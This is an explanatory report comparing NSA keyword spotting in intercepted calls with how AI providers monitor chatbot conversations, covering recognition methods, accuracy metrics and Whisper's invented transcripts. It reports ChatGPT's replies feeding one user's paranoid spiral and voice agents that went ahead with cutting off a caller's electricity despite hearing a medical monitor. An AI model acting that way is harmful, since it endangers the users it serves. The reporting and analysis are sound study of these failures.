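# Keyword spotting in intercepted speech as a precedent for monitoring AI conversations

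## Why agencies automated listening, and what AI companies now monitor

Keyword spotting software finds where chosen words or phrases occur in recorded or live speech. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has had such tools since at least 2004. Companies that run AI chatbots now search their users' conversations for signs of violence, fraud and child abuse. Like the NSA, they use software because they receive more talk than their staff could ever go through. The two jobs differ in important ways, but the NSA started about twenty years earlier, and leaked documents partly show what it tried and how well that worked.

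### Too few listeners

Thomas Drake, a trained linguist who worked at the NSA until 2008, told The Intercept, an American news site, that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the agency pushed hard to get more use out of the calls it was collecting. But "there weren't enough ears," he said. Eavesdropping on international calls was not new, but as long as a person had to hear each one, the agency could listen to only a tiny part of the traffic. The machine transcripts Drake saw were imperfect, but he valued them because he could search them.

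In 2000, roughly 10 million international communications passed in or out of Germany each day, some 800,000 of them by satellite, according to a 2001 European Parliament report on Western interception. The German Federal Intelligence Service ran about 75,000 of the satellite communications through a search engine each day, and logged about five under the rules that protect the German constitution. In theory the law would have let it search them all. Gerhard Schmid, who wrote the report, attributed the limit to technical restrictions, such as too little capacity for analysis. The search engine handled only faxes and telexes, which are easy to turn into text, and the service had no way to search voice calls for words.

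### The NSA's voice systems

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding academic and commercial work on speech recognition in the early 1970s. By about 1999 the NSA had a recogniser called Byblos, from the Boston company BBN Technologies, running at its headquarters in Fort Meade. That date comes from a leaked British paper, the SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group's *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), which said Byblos had been there "for at least 10 years". When GCHQ, the NSA's British partner, licensed Byblos in 2002, the NSA was using it as a research system, not for mass eavesdropping. The NSA used it in English for communications security, which means checking one's own side's traffic for leaks.

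The first tool to reach ordinary analysts was RHINEHART, which the NSA introduced as a prototype in 2004. Joseph Picone, who worked with the agency's language technology office as it built these tools, described RHINEHART in an internal newsletter article, *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (Picone, 2006). It relied on commercial software from a startup called Nexidia that searches for the sounds of a word without first making a transcript. Analysts could have calls checked against lists of terms as they arrived, or search months of stored traffic for a new term. Picone wrote that RHINEHART was in use throughout the agency by August 2006, but he put the number of analysts with access to any of the office's search tools for audio, images and text at "over two hundred", a small number for an organisation of the NSA's size.

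The NSA planned to switch on its next system, VoiceRT, in Baghdad in September 2006. The agency designed it to index 1 million "cuts" (intercepted pieces of voice traffic, such as a call or part of one) a day and to identify the language, dialect and speaker. Picone was writing a month before the launch, so the million is a design target, not a measure of the load VoiceRT actually carried. According to another NSA memo from that year, quoted by The Intercept, a single analyst would be able to sort through millions of cuts a day and look only at the small share that mattered.

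According to the intelligence agencies' budget request for 2013, the NSA retired VoiceRT during 2011 and 2012 and replaced it with a faster system. The new system, apparently called SPIRITFIRE, combined keyword search with transcripts of both sides of a conversation. Published sources do not cover later developments.

### What the ECHELON inquiries found

While the NSA was still experimenting, many Europeans believed that it could already pick out phone calls by keyword. ECHELON was the popular name for the system that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand used to intercept international communications. Lobster, a British magazine, reported a claim by Mike Frost, a former Canadian signals intelligence officer, that a voice recognition system called Oratory had been used on diplomatic calls for some years.

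Campbell (1999), a report for the European Parliament, found no evidence that any agency had keyword recognition for voice in operation, or that the technology was accurate enough to be worth using. Dictation software of the time needed an hour or more of training on a single speaker, and could still get a tenth of the words wrong. An interception system would also have to recognize speakers it had not been trained on, in any language, over a telephone line.

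Campbell's best figures came from an academic test on recorded American phone calls. The software found between 45% and 68% of the occurrences of 22 keywords, at a setting that allowed ten false alarms per keyword per hour. He calculated that if 1,000 genuine keywords came up in an hour, the system would miss at least 300 and raise 220 false alarms. That example assumes a keyword about every four seconds, which is rare in real speech. If only ten genuine keywords came up in an hour, the system would find five to seven and still raise 220 false alarms.

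Campbell also reports that from 1990 the Canadian signals intelligence agency paid a Montreal research centre, CRIM, to build a word spotter that could handle noisy calls. Three years later CRIM reported that word spotting "remains a difficult problem" and proposed to detect the topic of a call instead. It promised a working system by 1995 but was still experimenting four years after the proposal.

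The Parliament then set up its own committee, which reported in July 2001. The committee had no formal proof that ECHELON existed but no longer doubted it, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Echelon interception system*. Schmid wrote that, based on the information available to him, it was "not yet possible" to recognise words from any voice with enough accuracy.

The leaks have mostly not contradicted the two inquiries, though both were conducted from outside the agencies. GCHQ had Byblos in operational use from around 2004, and five years later the Working Group still judged the transcripts Byblos made unaided too inaccurate to have any value. Campbell was wrong, or at least went too far, in supposing that even moderate error rates could make keyword search worthless. The NSA gave RHINEHART to its analysts three years after the Parliament's report, even though the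 system made errors. A search that misses a good deal of the traffic still helps an analyst who would otherwise hear almost none of it.

### How far the leaked record can be trusted

Nearly everything known about these systems comes from the archive of Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Intercept published eleven documents or extracts with its main story in 2015, dating from June 2006 to February 2012. SPIRITFIRE appears only in a budget request, which describes plans for the following year. The NSA's current capabilities for processing intercepted speech are not public. They have very likely improved, given how much commercial tools have, but nobody outside the agency can say by how much.

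The two documents also had different purposes. Picone was writing for colleagues about his own office's product, and people in that position tell success stories. The British Working Group was advising the Security Service (MI5) on whether the technology was worth deploying, and it reported error rates, costs and disappointments. Where the two disagree, the British paper deserves more weight.

Official sources reveal little about the NSA's use of speech recognition. In a second article, The Intercept examined the main public reviews of NSA surveillance from the Snowden period, including reports by a presidential review group and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and found no mention of the technology. The board's chairman, David Medine, said its reports contained only what the intelligence agencies had agreed to declassify. Robert Litt, then the intelligence community's chief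 lawyer, said, "I am not acknowledging that these techniques exist even." Yet the NSA's own classification guide lists the existence of its speech-to-text models as unclassified. The leaked papers describe the tools' use in Iraq, Afghanistan and Latin America in some detail, but they don't establish how much the agency applied them to calls involving Americans.

### The steps that both systems share

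Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle in which they plan, collect, process, analyse and report, and the reports shape the next round of collection. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, set out its own procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The terms differ, but a monitored conversation goes through much the same stages in both.

| Step | Intercepted calls | Chats with an AI model |
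|---|---|---|
| Collect | The agency taps a satellite link, cable or radio signal | The user writes or speaks to the provider's model |
| Make searchable | Software turns speech into text or an index of sounds | Typed chats arrive as text |
| Match | Software compares each cut with a list of search terms | Classifiers (trained models that score a text for a category such as threats), reasoning models and blocklists pick out possible violations |
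| Rank | Software puts the most promising cuts first | Staff sort flagged cases by risk |
| Review | A linguist listens | Trained staff read the flagged chat in context |
| Act | The agency reports to other parts of government | The company bans the user, alerts a parent or goes to the police |
| Store | Months of traffic stay searchable | The provider keeps a log of the chat |

Storage comes last in the table, but it also affects matching. An NSA analyst who learned a new name could search for it in calls from months before. OpenAI tells its reviewers to consider patterns of behaviour over time, because a message that looks harmless alone may look different beside twenty others. Reviewers can make that comparison only if the company has kept the other messages.

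### What AI companies look for, and how much there is

OpenAI has expanded what it looks for in conversations. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. They were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were happening. By April 2026, OpenAI said it used automated systems to detect people planning violence and alerted parents when a teenager showed possible signs of acute distress. A new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material followed in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

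ChatGPT alone receives about 3 billion user messages a day, according to Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026), an Arabic-language news report from September that took the figure from the New York Post. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises a study by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, puts the mid-2025 count at about 2.5 billion a day from more than 700 million weekly users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT at more than 1 billion, though CTV News noted that when the company first announced a billion users in July, the figure covered all its products. The 3 billion figure is therefore probably low, since the daily total should be nearer 3.5 billion if people write as much as they did in 2025.

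Even 3 billion messages a day is 3,000 times the number of cuts that VoiceRT's designers had in mind, though a message is usually much shorter than a phone call. Very few of these messages lead to a police referral. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI published no baseline for that number. If 3 billion messages a day is used as a rough baseline, the quarter's referrals come to about one for every 1.4 billion messages. The agencies' shortage of listeners also has a parallel at OpenAI, where a very small team can't keep up with the millions of messages it has to review, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

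AI conversations vary in how closely they resemble a tapped phone call. A typed chat is already text, so it needs no speech recognition. In a spoken chat, the provider knows exactly what its model said, but software still has to work out what the user said, and the old recognition errors can recur there. An AI may also carry or answer calls and messages between people, for instance when an assistant picks up the phone for someone, translates a call or works through an inbox. OpenAI's "dots" are agents that run all the time and, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), work across whatever apps the user connects, with a separate check before they act. Exchanges between people that an AI handles come closest to interception, because the person at the other end may have no account with the provider and no idea that its software is involved.

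### Where the provider's position differs

Eavesdroppers have to work with whatever audio they can intercept. The SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group noted that one set of British intercepts, mostly of Northern Irish speakers, had both sides of each call merged into a single recording, which makes speech recognition harder. An AI provider doesn't have this problem with a typed chat, because its own model is one of the two parties and the provider holds a clean text of the whole exchange with each side labelled.

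The provider can also change the conversation as it happens, which the NSA could not do with a phone call it intercepted. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for help with violence, to leave operational detail out of answers on sensitive subjects, and to point people in distress towards help. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will no longer give teenagers practical details about weapons, whether or not they show violent intent, and that the company may end chats fixated on violence. A mild response can rest on a weak suspicion, so it requires less accuracy. Wrongly withholding a paragraph annoys the user, which is far less harmful than wrongly sending the police.

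The danger may also come from the model itself. Fortune (2025) reported that Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral while talking with ChatGPT. Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot, helped him get out of it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full chats. A search of Brooks's own messages for threats would probably have found very little, because much of what mattered was in ChatGPT's replies. A provider therefore has to monitor its customers and also its own product, which the NSA's tools did not have to do.

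### Four measures

A few numbers describe how well any such system works. Suppose a provider has 1,000 conversations, and 20 of them contain a real threat. The base rate, the share of all conversations that contain what the system is looking for, is 2%. If the software flags 15 of those 20, its recall, the share of threatening conversations it catches, is 75%.

It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 5%. The reviewer now has 64 flagged conversations to read, and only 15 of them contain a threat. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are correctly flagged, is therefore about 23%. With the same software, precision gets worse as the base rate falls.

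## Making speech searchable

Before software can look for a word in a phone call, it has to turn the sound into symbols it can compare. By 2006 engineers had three ways of doing this, and all three survive in some form today. A single search term can illustrate them. Picone suggested several terms for finding calls about explosive devices, including obvious ones like "detonator" and less obvious ones like "hydrogen peroxide", a bleach that can also be used in homemade explosives.

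### Phonetic search

RHINEHART's phonetic search engine was Nexidia's NEXminer. NICE's *The Phonetic Advantage*, a sales page for the engine, outlines how it indexes speech by phonemes, the smallest units of speech, without needing a dictionary. In *A Phonetic Search Approach to the 2006 NIST Spoken Term Detection Evaluation*, Wallace, Vogt and Sridharan (2007) give a full account of a similar engine, which they entered in a test held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NEXminer may have differed in its details.

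The engine does much of its processing before anyone searches. A recogniser converts the recording into a stream of likely speech sounds. When it cannot reliably distinguish between two sounds, such as a D and a T, it keeps both. The software then stores the possible sequences of 11 consecutive sounds in a database.

Suppose an analyst types "hydrogen peroxide". A pronunciation dictionary turns the phrase into 15 sounds: HH AY D R AH JH AH N for the first word and P ER AA K S AY D for the second. If a word isn't in the dictionary, as is often the case with names, the software guesses the pronunciation from the spelling. Fifteen sounds won't fit into runs of 11 sounds, so the software splits the phrase at syllable boundaries into overlapping pieces, such as "hydrogen per" and "gen peroxide". It searches for each piece, then checks that the matches overlap in the right order.

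Searching only for exact matches would miss many occurrences of a word, because on telephone speech the recogniser's best guess had an error rate of 45%, counted in sounds. The search therefore accepts near matches and adds a penalty for each wrong sound. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the speaker actually made the sound in the search term, given the sound the recogniser output. Suppose the recogniser output a T where "hydrogen" has a D, and 20% of its Ts are really Ds. The penalty is −log(0.2), about 1.6. If it output an M instead, and only one M in a thousand is really a D, the penalty is about 6.9.

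The software adds up the penalties, drops any candidate whose total exceeds a limit, and adjusts the remaining scores for how well the audio fits. A small neural network then corrects for the length of the term, because a long phrase gets more penalties even when the speaker said it.

"Hydrogen peroxide" suits this method because few other phrases sound like it. A short word such as "war" also turns up inside "award" and "Warsaw". Wallace and colleagues got much better results with two-word terms than with single words, though the engine missed more of the two-word terms even at its loosest setting.

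### Word lattices

BBN Technologies entered the same NIST test with a system built on Byblos, the recogniser that the NSA already had at Fort Meade. Miller, Kleber and colleagues describe the system in *Rapid and Accurate Spoken Term Detection*. Byblos recognised whole words from a large but fixed vocabulary. It produced a lattice, a network of competing words, rather than a single transcript. Each word had one probability for how well it matched the audio and another for how likely it was to follow the words before it.

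Suppose someone says "hydrogen peroxide" on a bad line. The recogniser's best guess might be "hydrogen for oxide", with "peroxide" on a less likely path through the lattice. The system estimates a word's probability as the share of the lattice's total likelihood that belongs to paths containing that word. Say this is 90% for "hydrogen" and 30% for "peroxide".

The indexer then lists, for every word in the vocabulary, each place where the word may occur and its probability there, and discards the lattices. A search for "hydrogen peroxide" fetches the lists for both words and looks for places where "peroxide" closely follows "hydrogen". The phrase gets the lower of the two probabilities, here 30%. This shortcut can return a phrase that no single path contained, but it still did slightly better than an exact search because it sometimes recovered phrases whose words the recogniser had found only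 separately. It also cut the English index from 33 MB per hour of speech to 0.9 MB.

Whether 30% is enough depends on how rare the term is. Under NIST's penalties for misses and false alarms, BBN's system reported a candidate when its probability exceeded roughly *N* / (*T*/1000 + *N*), where *N* is the number of times the system expects the term to occur and *T* is the length of the audio in seconds. In three hours of audio, a term expected once needs a probability of only about 8%, and one expected 100 times needs about 90%. The system would therefore report our "peroxide" at 30%, but not a common word like "yeah" at the same probability.

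Keeping the alternatives makes the index much larger. For English, it grew from about 10,700 words per hour of speech to 86,400, and for Levantine Arabic from 7,100 to 153,700. But the score on NIST's scale, where 1 is perfect, also rose, from 0.75 to 0.85 for English and from 0.24 to 0.41 for Levantine.

### A single transcript

The simplest method keeps only the best guess and searches it as ordinary text. On the bad line above, the transcript would read "hydrogen for oxide" and the search would find nothing. But a person can read a transcript, and other software can translate it or classify it by topic, while an index of sounds does little more than show where a phrase may occur.

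Statewatch's *USA- NSA* quotes The Intercept's 2015 finding that the NSA was producing both rough transcripts and phonetic representations of calls. Nexidia eventually used both too. Speech Technology's *Nexidia Brings Neural Phonetic Speech Analytics to Audio Discovery* describes a product for lawyers that combines the phonetic index with word-level transcripts.

### Speed, storage and rare words

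The two entries in NIST's test allow a rough comparison.

| | Phonetic search (Wallace and colleagues) | Word lattices (Miller and colleagues) | Single transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time per hour of speech | 18 hours, not optimised | 43 hours, or 2.7 in a faster version | About the same as for lattices |
| Index per hour of speech | 558 MB | About 1 MB | Roughly 0.06 MB of plain text |
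| Search speed | 5 hours of speech per second | Under 0.01 seconds per term, on 3 hours of speech | Text lookup |
| Names and rare words | Any word whose pronunciation the software can guess | Words in the vocabulary, with a fallback to sounds | Words in the vocabulary |
| Needs for a new language | A recogniser for its sounds | Transcribed speech and a large body of text | The same as for lattices |

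The NSA designed VoiceRT to handle a million cuts a day. If the average cut lasted three minutes, which is a guess, that is 50,000 hours of speech a day. At that volume, BBN's more accurate version would have needed about 90,000 processors running around the clock, and its faster version just under 6,000. The lattice index would have grown by about 50 GB a day and the phonetic one by 28 TB. Searching a day's traffic phonetically would have taken one processor nearly three hours.

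Engineers usually gave speed as the reason to prefer phonetic indexing. Wallace and colleagues cite a December 2006 talk by J. Picone, almost certainly the author of the NSA articles, for the view that full speech recognition might be too slow for some large-scale uses. Their own engine took far longer to index an hour of speech than BBN's faster version did, so it doesn't support the argument. However, they had not tried to make indexing efficient, whereas Nexidia presumably had.

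Phonetic search had a clearer advantage with names and unusual words. Wallace and colleagues point out that people typically search for rare words, and they cite an earlier study in which up to 12–15% of search terms fell outside the recogniser's vocabulary. A purely word-based system can't find those terms. BBN therefore also stored the sounds of the best transcript and searched them for unknown words. In Levantine Arabic, this fallback did about as well as the main method on one test set and much worse on another. In Mandarin, BBN found no setting that did more good than harm, so its system returned nothing for unknown words.

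On English phone calls, the lattice system was far more accurate overall, scoring 0.83 on NIST's scale against 0.09. Some of that gap must come from training data, because BBN trained on 2,300 hours of telephone speech and Wallace's team on about 160 hours of speech.

### The plan for 90 languages

BBN's system needed a lot of material for each language. The English material included about a billion words of text. For Levantine Arabic, BBN had 57 hours of recordings and transcripts of 250 hours of speech. It had no large pronunciation dictionary for Levantine, so it mostly treated a word's spelling as its pronunciation. The recogniser's word error rate was 43% for Levantine and 15% for English.

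Even less was available for many of the languages the NSA needed. Picone (2006), in *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)*, explained that most of the languages the agency cared about would never be profitable for a software company. NEXminer handled English, Spanish and a few Middle Eastern languages and dialects, and he doubted that any commercial product would ever cover all the languages the agency needed. The agency's research group was therefore developing Universal Phonetic Recognition, which was designed for more than 90 languages.

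The system would combine sounds specific to one language with "universal" sounds. Sounds are easier to reuse than words because two unrelated languages may both have a P and an S, even though they share hardly any vocabulary. To add a language, the NSA would draw on its own linguists' knowledge and on public language resources. Picone wrote that this would let the agency respond to a new need "within minutes". He also expected analysts at posts without speakers of a language to type a query in English and get results translated into English.

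Setting up a language in minutes may well have been possible, but he gave no accuracy figures to show whether the resulting searches were any good. Wallace and colleagues agreed that phonetic search looked promising for languages with little training data and might be the only feasible method for some. But their engine had a great deal of trouble with English phone calls, even though English has more training data than almost any other language.

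### Live alerts and repeated searches

NEXminer's live alerts came from standing lists of terms, which Picone called dictionaries. Once an analyst put "hydrogen peroxide" on a list, any later call that seemed to contain the term produced an alert soon after the call arrived. The agency planned to combine such alerts with other information, such as a mobile phone's location.

Analysts could also search stored traffic as often as they liked. Picone compared intelligence to a puzzle in which the importance of a piece becomes clear only later. If investigators learned in June that a group was buying hydrogen peroxide, an analyst could search for the phrase in calls from March that nobody had had a reason to hear. Analysts could also refine a search by trial and error. If "operation" brought up too many calls about hospitals, they could try a narrower search on the same calls.

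In his example of a success, analysts working on Persian-language traffic searched for very ordinary terms, "negotiations" or "America", and found a call in which an important Iranian target discussed the formation of the new Iraqi government. A linguist then transcribed it word for word. Picone doesn't say how many other calls the search returned.

A live alert needs only enough processing to keep up with the traffic. Repeated searches also need an index that the agency keeps for months, which affects the privacy of everyone whose speech is in it. A search can find only what the speech recogniser saved. If the agency had stored just the best-guess transcripts, no search for "peroxide" would have found the passage transcribed as "hydrogen for oxide".

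### Speech recognition since then

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has made the single transcript the default. It covers 99 languages, and anyone can download it and run it on a laptop. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for Whisper's large version, eight times as many as its nearest open rival. A newer system, Omnilingual ASR, covers more than 1,600 languages. So free software now covers many times more languages than the NSA's 2006 target, which Picone did not foresee. Quality still varies by language. The large version of Whisper got fewer than 15% of characters wrong in 35 of the 58 languages Zolkepli tested.

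Transcription also takes much less hardware than it did. In tests reported in *Massive Open-Vocabulary Keyword Spotting* (Barreiros, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), a version of Whisper took two to four minutes to transcribe an hour of speech on one graphics card. At that rate, about 60 to 150 cards could handle the 50,000 hours a day for which BBN's best system would have needed 90,000 processors.

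Rare words remain a problem, even though Whisper has no fixed vocabulary. Barreiros and colleagues found that Whisper, unaided, recognised 53% of the specialist terms in recorded research talks, 40% of the chosen keywords in a Chinese test set and 71% of the medical terms in Portuguese consultations. Modern recognisers rely heavily on how likely each word is, and technical terms and unfamiliar names are usually unlikely.

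Their remedy uses keyword spotting to assist transcription. A speech synthesiser pronounces each term on a list, and a classifier compares the result with the recording. Whisper then receives the terms that seem to be present as a hint before it transcribes. This raised the Chinese figure from 40% to 71% and the figure for the research talks slightly, to 57%. Both lists came from the correct transcripts, which made the task easier. With an unedited list of 16,062 medical words, recall barely changed and the transcripts as a whole got worse. Wrong hints can also lead Whisper to write words that nobody said, so a monitor that used its watch list this way could insert "hydrogen peroxide" into the transcript of a conversation about something else.

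Other researchers still match a term directly against the sound. *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices* (Segal-Feldman, Bradlow and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes a typed word and generates a filter specific to that word, even if the word wasn't in the training data. A second network uses the filter to decide whether the word occurs in a recording. The system is small enough for portable devices and also works with people speaking a second language.

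### Words nobody said

Older recognisers mostly got words wrong, but Whisper can also produce whole sentences that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips of recorded interviews through it in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group without it. When one speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added several sentences, including one about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people.

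The researchers confirmed invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4%. Across the two runs, these clips produced 312 faulty transcriptions, and Koenecke and colleagues put 19% of them in a category they called perpetuation of violence, which also includes sexual innuendo and stereotypes about groups. That is about 59 transcriptions, or roughly one in 450 of the total. Including false claims about people and fake messages from broadcasters or websites brings the share of inventions that were harmful in some way to 38%. If real threats are rarer than one in 450 in the monitored speech, which seems very likely, a violence filter applied to such transcripts could raise more alarms over invented threats than over real ones.

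OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and in December only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text. The team found none in transcripts from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they compared the services on clips chosen because Whisper had failed on them, which favours its rivals. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, used a larger group of speakers and reached a similar result. At least 0.9% of Whisper's transcriptions contained invented text, 53 of the 56 confirmed cases came from speakers with aphasia, and the other five services had none. Those transcripts date from October 2023, so they are weak evidence about current products.

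Pauses cause much of the invented text. Mei and colleagues found that it became more likely as the share of silence in a recording rose, and background noise also raised the risk. Zolkepli explains that Whisper produces its text with a language model, which continues with plausible words when the audio contains little usable speech.

Whisper often produces text for clips that contain no speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that the large version of Whisper wrote something for 99.97% of clips of city noise, compared with 13.5% for a recogniser of a different design. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier measurement of 40.3% for the same model on other non-speech audio. Such figures differ largely because researchers count different things. On Zolkepli's clips of empty rooms, Whisper produced words 62% of the time and at least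 a full stop every time. Most of the output is also harmless. In the city noise test, Whisper transcribed more than half of the clips as the single word "so".

Real calls are mostly speech, which makes invented text less common. Zolkepli searched ordinary recordings for two obvious signs of it: words where a separate detector found no voice, and long runs of repetition. These signs appeared in 0.4% of clips from business conference calls, 2.9% from meetings and 55% from noisy online videos. An intercepted call with hold music or an open line would probably fall between the conference calls and the online videos.

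Speech recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also produce text from audio that contains no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech, tested newer recognisers on files of pure noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25% of the files, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29%.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce invented text. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) showed that the model's internal activity can be used to predict when it will invent text. Adjusting that activity cut the rate on non-speech clips from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Zolkepli found a much larger loss in a Malay version of Whisper whose makers had trained it to stay silent over noise. It wrote words for only 9% of non-speech sounds,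 but it recovered just 41% of short spoken phrases, against 70% for the original. An agency or a provider that installed it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more real speech. Zolkepli's own version, which was also trained on recordings of people saying the commonly invented phrases, improved on both measures.

### Checking what people type and say to an AI

In a typed chat, a search for "hydrogen peroxide" finds every message that contains the phrase. It misses a message that uses "H2O2" instead, but only because the searcher didn't include that term.

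In a spoken chat, recognition errors can affect both sides of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), GPT‑4o generated speech directly from speech, so OpenAI transcribed the model's audio as well as the user's. It then ran its existing text moderation model over both transcripts and blocked replies that might be harmful. A separate classifier checked the audio itself, but only to stop the conversation if the model drifted out of its assigned voice. OpenAI acknowledged that scoring the text alone could miss background noises and sound effects in the model's output.

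OpenAI's newer voice models can listen and talk at the same time. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. If the system detects something unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken warning, show sources of help on the screen or end the call. These checks are the counterpart of the NSA's live alerts. OpenAI also applies the same monitoring and review that it uses for typed chats. It doesn't specify whether the live checks use the audio or a transcript.

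Transcripts leave out much of what can be heard in a call. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) presents 183 scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same but the sound changes what a voice agent should do. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Whisper's transcripts omitted 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. An AI provider that monitors only transcripts could therefore miss a second person telling a frightened user what to say.

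Giving a model the audio directly helps only partly. Mangla tested 28 systems that hear the call. When the sound indicated that the caller needed protection, they went ahead with the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for a system that read only the transcript. Often they had noticed the sound. All four leading systems identified the medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway. The systems also acted on panic or gasping far more reliably than on quiet resignation or confusion, which is worrying if the aim is to detect despair. These percentages may not apply to monitoring real speech, because most of the voices were synthetic and the systems were choosing actions rather than looking for danger.

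Putting the sound into words did help. When Mangla gave a text-only model a written description of how the caller sounded, it chose correctly on 76% of the emotional calls where nobody had spelled out the rule. No system working from the audio alone got above 57%. The descriptions came from the scenarios' specifications, and a real system would do worse because it would have to produce them itself.

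Researchers working on detecting harmful speech have run into the same difficulty. *Beyond Content* (2026) introduces a collection of toxic speech that includes clips in which only the tone is offensive. GPT-4o Audio, now an old model, scored below 35% in each of the seven categories. *AudioGuard* (2026) uses two checkers, one for the transcript and one for the sound. The sound checker did much better than general audio models at recognising types of voice and harmful noises. The text checker became more robust when its training included transcripts with errors.

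## How accurate keyword search in speech is

Most published scores for keyword search in speech use a measure called term-weighted value. NIST introduced it for the 2006 test that BBN and Wallace's team entered, and American intelligence researchers were still using it ten years later. The measure subtracts a heavy penalty for false hits from the share of words found, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that the system found 60% of the words. The size of the penalty rests on some rather arbitrary assumptions.

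### Term-weighted value

The scorer calculates two probabilities for each search term. The miss probability is the share of the term's real occurrences that the system failed to report. The false-alarm probability is the number of false hits divided by the number of chances the system had to make one. Speech doesn't come in countable chances, so NIST assumes one per second, a number that it set arbitrarily, according to NIST's *OpenKWS13 Keyword Search Evaluation Plan* (2013). The score is then:

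term-weighted value = 1 − the average over all terms of (miss probability + 999.9 × false-alarm probability)

A perfect system scores 1 and a system that reports nothing scores 0. A system that raises enough false alarms scores below 0, and there is no lower limit.

Suppose that people say "detonator" 20 times in ten hours of recordings, and the system finds 15 of them and reports two false hits. The miss probability is 5/20, or 0.25. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, and subtracting the 20 real occurrences leaves 35,980 chances for a false alarm. The penalty for the two false hits is 999.9 × 2/35,980, or about 0.06. The score is 1 − 0.25 − 0.06, or about 0.69.

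One false hit per hour lowers a system's score by 999.9/3,600, or about 0.28, the same as missing 28% of the real occurrences. At four false hits per hour, a system scores below zero even if it misses nothing.

The figure of 999.9 comes partly from a guess about what an analyst's time is worth. NIST gives a correct hit a value of 1 and a false hit a penalty of 0.1, so an analyst should be willing to check up to ten false hits to get one real one. NIST also assumes that a term comes up in one second out of every 10,000, or about once in 2.8 hours. That leaves 9,999 seconds without the term for each second with it, and multiplying 9,999 by 0.1 gives 999.9.

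That trade-off changes when a term is much rarer. Suppose a word occurs once in 1,000 hours of speech. A system that finds it but also makes one false hit per hour scores a respectable 0.72, yet the analyst has to check 1,000 false hits to find the real one. The score also doesn't reflect how long the list of terms is, because it is an average over terms. With 100 terms that each produce one false hit per hour, the analyst gets 100 false hits for every hour of speech. If each takes half a minute to check, that is 50 minutes of work, almost as long as listening to the recording.

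NIST's official score also leaves out any term that never occurs in the test recordings, because its miss probability would be undefined. NIST planned to calculate a second version that included these terms. A watch list for bomb-making consists largely of terms that hardly anybody says, and false hits on those would take up an analyst's day. Harper (2011), in *Babel*, a briefing on a US intelligence research programme, says that, with hindsight, the designers of the 2006 test would simply have counted false alarms per hour.

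The measure is too strict in one respect. A hit counts only if the exact written form appears in the reference transcript within half a second of the reported time. If the speaker said "detonators" and the system reported "detonator", NIST counts a false alarm, although an analyst would probably find the hit useful.

### What the 2006 test found

*Results of the 2006 Spoken Term Detection Evaluation* (Fiscus, Ajot and colleagues, 2007) describes a ten-team test that used recordings in Arabic, English and Mandarin. BBN scored 0.83 on English phone calls, the highest score on telephone speech. That score was based on three hours of audio and about 1,000 terms, from "yeah" to the name of a baseball pitcher.

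These conditions were favourable. BBN had thousands of hours of recorded calls to learn from, and the SIRDCC Speech Technology Working Group noted that most large collections of this kind consisted of rather artificial conversations between paid volunteers, often college students. BBN again came first on phone calls in other languages, but scored only 0.38 in Mandarin and 0.35 in Levantine Arabic.

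Miller and colleagues measured where their system lost accuracy on practice recordings. In English, the lattices contained enough of the real occurrences for a score of 0.96, ignoring false alarms. Ranking some wrong candidates above right ones lowered the score to 0.90, and imperfect thresholds for accepting candidates lowered it to 0.85. In Mandarin, the same calculation started at 0.55 and ended at 0.34. Nearly half the possible score in Mandarin was therefore lost before any search took place, because the recogniser had not kept the right word even as an unlikely alternative. Some of the loss in both foreign languages was an artefact of the exact-match rule, since transcribers had often spelled the same word in several ways in the Levantine calls and had marked word boundaries inconsistently in the Mandarin ones.

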